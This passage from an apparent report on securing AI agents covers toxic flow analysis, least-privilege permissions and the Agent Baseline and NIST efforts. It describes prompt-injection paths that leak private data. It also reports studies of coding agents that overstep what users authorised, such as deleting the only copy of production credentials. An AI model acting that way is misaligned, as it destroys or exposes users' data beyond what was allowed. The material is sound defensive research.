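But like the NVD's product statements, these lists leave out permissions and data flows, so two firms could have identical lists even if only one has the leak. Czarniak (2026) similarly says of ordinary software, in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, guidance from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, that watching which libraries actually run reveals far more about exploitable risk than a static list does.

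Inventory tools for agents also find parts more easily than connections, which are needed to trace a leak. *AgentFlow* (2026) compares three programs that analyse an agent's source code and draw a graph of its parts. The paper's own program found a median of 17 parts and 28 connections per project. Agent-Wiz found four parts and no connections. Agentic Radar found 2.5 parts and two connections, and failed on 29 projects. The comparison used the paper's own test set, and a longer list of connections isn't necessarily more accurate.

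Even a perfect analysis of the source code would miss some exposures. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) gives the example of two MCP tools, one that writes files and one that runs commands. Neither calls the other, so a conventional analysis finds no link, but a model can use the first to write a malicious program and the second to run it. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) describes a method that traces data through the code of an MCP server. This can reveal a dangerous path inside the server, but not the order in which a model uses separate tools, because that order isn't in the code.

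### Working out effective authority

Adding up an agent's permissions can overstate or understate what it can do. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) explains that a simple map of what leads to what cannot show when an action needs several things at once. Suppose a payment needs approval from both a finance system and a manager's phone app. An agent that controls only the finance system cannot make the payment. But if one administrator's account can reset both, a diagram that shows them as separate overstates the protection.

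The ability to change settings matters too, because an assistant whose web access is off can still send web requests if it can edit the file that turns that access on.

Credentials may be the hardest part to list. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post that draws on public comments, describes people giving agents their own passwords and leaving long-lived keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that runs under an employee's account has all of that account's access, and it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether the agent or the employee acted. A firm therefore needs to look for credentials an agent could find, as well as those somebody gave it.

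### Searching a small tool graph

*Toxic flow analysis* looks for paths through which an agent could send private data to an outsider. Suppose the office assistant has four tools:

| Tool | Brings in strangers' text | Opens private data | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open files | No | Yes | No |
| Request web pages | Yes | No | Yes |
| Convert currency, using a table stored in the firm | No | No | No |

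The model receives each tool's output and can use it in a call to any other tool, so the analysis treats all the tools as connected. A toxic flow combines the three abilities Willison warned about, one from each column, and a single tool can supply more than one of them. Two tools bring in text from strangers, two give access to private data and one sends data out, so there are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 toxic flows. One is the salary leak. In another, hostile text on a web page makes the model send out the employee's mail.

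Suppose a firewall limits web requests to three trusted addresses that neither display strangers' text nor pass data on. All four flows become impossible, but an analysis based on the tools' descriptions would still report them. It might also report a flow the firm wants, such as sending the monthly sales figures to its accountants. To avoid these false alarms, an analyst has to add the firewall's rules and the purpose of the task to the graph. Mistakes in the table can also hide a real flow, such as the Supabase leak through replies to support tickets.

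The graph can also change during a task. If the assistant has to summarise an email in Portuguese, it might find a translation service through MCP and connect to it. The service receives any text the assistant sends, so data has a new way to leave the firm. Even with the web restriction in place, a stranger's email could now direct the assistant to send mail or files to the service. The firm could repeat the analysis before letting an agent use any new tool. The firewall would also stop this leak if the connection to the service has to pass through it.

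Czarniak recommends monitoring data flows while the agent runs, but acknowledges that tracking untrusted data through a language model is still a complex problem. In an ordinary program, an analyst can mark a piece of data as untrusted and follow it from one variable to the next. A language model combines everything in its input, so it is hard to tell which words in its output came from a stranger's email. The cautious approach is to treat all output as untrusted once the model has received untrusted data, but this causes more false alarms.

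### Choosing smaller permissions

After finding a toxic flow, the firm needs someone with the power to break it. One option is a rule against dangerous pairs of permissions, as in *AGENTCAP* (2026), a system that checks each tool call before it runs. This rule would stop the office assistant from having access to private files and the unrestricted web at the same time. The assistant could still read the files first and leak them once it had web access, unless it had to forget the files or stay barred from the web after reading them.

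*PRISM* (2026) instead chooses an agent's tools before a session begins. It uses a measure from attack graphs called the *blast radius*, which is how much an attacker could reach after compromising one point.

Somebody has to know which permissions a task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is easier for agents than for employees, because an agent's task arrives as text that software can read. A program can therefore work out the permissions whenever somebody assigns a task. The evaluation found this feasible. An agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, but NIST warns that agents may find forgotten credentials elsewhere.

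*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can choose an agent's permissions themselves. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic command-line tasks. Given the instructions and the computer's environment, a model must decide which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and programs checked whether the agent could finish the work and whether attacks succeeded.

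Frontier models often withheld permissions that a task required and, in the same task, granted access to sensitive files that it didn't need. More reasoning made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, either granting too much access or too little.

The researchers got better results by splitting the job in two. The model first simulated the task to find everything it might need, then questioned each permission on the list. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often against every model tested. (A different benchmark, in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), is also called AuthBench. It tests whether an authorisation system blocks actions that a task does not call for.)

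Some tasks have no single smallest permission that covers them. For example, an agent that needs only mail could use a permission for mail and contacts or one for mail and calendars, and neither is strictly smaller. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found choices of this kind in 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its online services, and in 3.2% of tasks for Google's services. Microsoft's own scale for permissions doesn't always help with the choice, because it gives the same level to a permission that reaches 11 endpoints (the addresses through which programs use a service) and one that reaches 355.

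Training can also reduce the problem. In *Least-Privilege Post-Training for Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), Tu and Tu trained a small model to use only the authority a task needs, and its rate of excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. A firm would still need controls outside the model for the remaining errors.

### Agents that do more than their users asked

Excess permissions can cause harm without an attacker. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary requests and recorded whether the agents exceeded what the user had authorised. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production credentials. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, using the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

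The researchers created 500 scenarios and ran about 7,500 tests with four coding agents and six models, though not in every combination. They counted a run as overeager if the agent made an unauthorised change or read sensitive data without authorisation. The table shows results for the three models tested in all four agents.

| Agent | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
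| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |

When both used Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code was overeager about 25 times as often as OpenHands, which asks before continuing. This is strong evidence that the software around a model can greatly change its behaviour. But the agents differ in other ways, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap is due to OpenHands asking first.

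OpenHands also completed the largest share of tasks, but the researchers excluded its runs that timed out. If some of those runs were waiting for an answer, the table understates how often asking kept OpenHands from finishing a task.

A separate test used 76 scenarios, each with two prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the agent was allowed to do. Without that statement, Claude Code's overeager rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. Stating the limits therefore seems to help, and a test whose prompts include them may make an agent look safer than it is in everyday use.

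The size of this effect is uncertain. With GLM-4.6, it fell from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points when the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios. The overall rates may also be too high, because in a check of 50 runs, a human reviewer rejected about a quarter of the automatic judge's positive verdicts. All the rejected verdicts were in one type of scenario.

A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. The method was designed to concentrate on the scenarios that most often produced such behaviour, so the figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary work.

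### A harmful event and a standing exposure

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, use the term *authorisation-execution gap* for the difference between what a user means to authorise and what an agent does. In their example, Alice asks an agent to book an economy flight from New York to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250. The gap can arise in three ways:

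- **Incomplete instructions.** Alice has not said whether the limit includes taxes, or what to do if no flight qualifies.
- **Misleading material.** The booking site recommends business class, and the agent treats this as Alice's preference.
- **Divided work.** One agent chooses an 8 a.m. flight, and another chooses an economy ticket for $235. A booking service then adds $28 in taxes and fees without checking the budget, so Alice pays $263.

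The overcharge is a single event, but the exposure lasts for as long as nothing compares the final price with Alice's limit. If the fees had been $10, she would have paid $245 with no overcharge, and the exposure would have been the same. The two DROP TABLE commands that Salomon and colleagues describe were also events, and the exposure was that the agents had the power to delete customer accounts while doing authorised work.

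A refund would deal with the event, but the exposure would remain until somebody added a price check. Wu and colleagues recommend running checks like this while an agent is working, because nobody can foresee everything it will read or pass on. They also accept that limited workflows and human approval can reduce risk substantially. Their paper is a position paper, so it does not measure how well the proposed checks work.

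A check can also enforce the wrong rule. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between whether a policy expresses what the user intended and whether the agent follows it. If somebody had entered Alice's limit as $300, the agent could have followed the policy and still overspent.

Approvals can fail in similar ways. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for three agent products, covering flaws that have all since been fixed. In 12 cases, the approval did not cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a coding agent receives access to a file for one step and keeps it afterwards. The leftover access is a standing exposure even if the agent never opens the file again.

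### Agent Baseline and NIST's identity project

In the summer of 2026, the software companies Docker, Snyk and Keycard published Agent Baseline, a guide to running agents safely in large organisations. It has six outcomes, which Docker describes as a continuous loop. For the office assistant, they might look like this:

| Outcome | Possible action |
|---|---|
| Discover | List every assistant, its owner and what it can reach |
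| Constrain | Block web requests to unknown addresses |
| Authorise | Check that each action fits the employee's task |
| Observe | Record which files and addresses the assistant uses |
| Validate | Try to send a dummy file to an outside server |
| Respond | Turn off the web tool and cancel exposed credentials |

According to Agentpedia, the outcomes contain 35 controls, whose identifiers may change before version 1.0. The number can be daunting. *The Agent Baseline* (Huszcza, 2026) describes a reader at the Black Hat security conference who thought the guide was right but still didn't know what to do back at work. A firm could start with the assistants that handle its most sensitive data instead of applying all 35 controls everywhere.

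Keycard's *Agent Baseline* applies the outcomes to incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic agents during cybersecurity evaluations. It concludes that the systems around the agents failed to enforce their limits, though it acknowledges that the companies' public accounts are incomplete. The exercise shows that the guide can be used to explain a known failure, but not that it can help prevent one, which is much harder.

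NIST's work focuses on identifying agents and controlling what they may do. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked how to set minimum permissions when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined from several sources. They also proposed tracking where prompts and data come from, which would help with toxic flow analysis. The project would initially cover agents inside organisations, but not external agents from untrusted sources.

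The proposal received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Many of the filings to a separate NIST request called for agents to have their own identities, narrow permissions and credentials that organisations can cancel quickly. The Technology Policy Institute summarises the filings in *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

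NIST has since published a summary of the comments and is still inviting feedback. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". The page still lists a draft project description as a future step, so firms do not yet have the practical guide NIST plans to produce.

### Whether tracking reduces harm

None of these studies or guides compares organisations that track exposures with organisations that do not, on either incidents or exposure times. The experiments show that particular controls can change what agents do. The companies' guides mostly offer advice, and their statistics concern other questions. For example, *The State of the Agent*, from Rubrik Zero Labs, part of a company that sells security products, reports the opinions of IT and security leaders, 86% of whom expected agents to outpace their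 own company's safeguards within a year.

Czarniak cites a Mandiant figure that attackers now exploit vulnerabilities an average of seven days before a patch exists. This is a good reason to limit what a compromised system can reach instead of relying on patches. But the figure concerns ordinary vulnerabilities and is not evidence that firms using attack paths or exposure records suffer fewer break-ins.

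Simple before-and-after comparisons could mislead. Suppose a firm knows of ten exposures and closed each in 20 days. It then starts a tracking programme and finds 40 more that have been open for 300 days. Even if it closes them all immediately, its average exposure time rises from 20 days to 244. Better logging could also increase recorded incidents by revealing thefts that staff would previously have missed. It would be fairer to have independent testers inspect a random sample of agents before and after the programme and count those with a working path to serious harm. Comparing the results with those of similar teams that had not yet started would help separate the programme's effect from other changes.

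Such a study should also measure the drawbacks of controls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the legitimate actions a control blocks, the burden on users and any delays, as well as the attacks it prevents. *Permission Denied* (2026) does part of this by testing 12 coding agents under increasingly strict limits on network access, files and administrator rights. The operating system enforced the limits, so the agents could not simply ignore them. The effects on performance and cost varied by model, so a firm would need to test its own agents to estimate the effects of a restriction.

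Employees spend more time on approvals as they use assistants more. If 40 assistants each make 25 web requests a day, employees must review 1,000 requests, which takes nearly three hours of their combined time at ten seconds each. If one request in 10,000 is hostile, each employee will see one about every 400 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. NIST also warns of approval fatigue, so more requests can make each approval less effective. A firm could instead let requests to trusted addresses through automatically and ask employees only about the rest.

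Logging interrupts people less, but somebody has to store, protect and review the records. Czarniak recommends recording an agent's actions, inputs, reasoning and outputs. For the office assistant, that would put copies of private mail and salary figures in the log, where another employee or agent might read them. Recording only the file's name, the destination address and the time would reveal less, but investigators might not be able to tell which salaries had left the firm.
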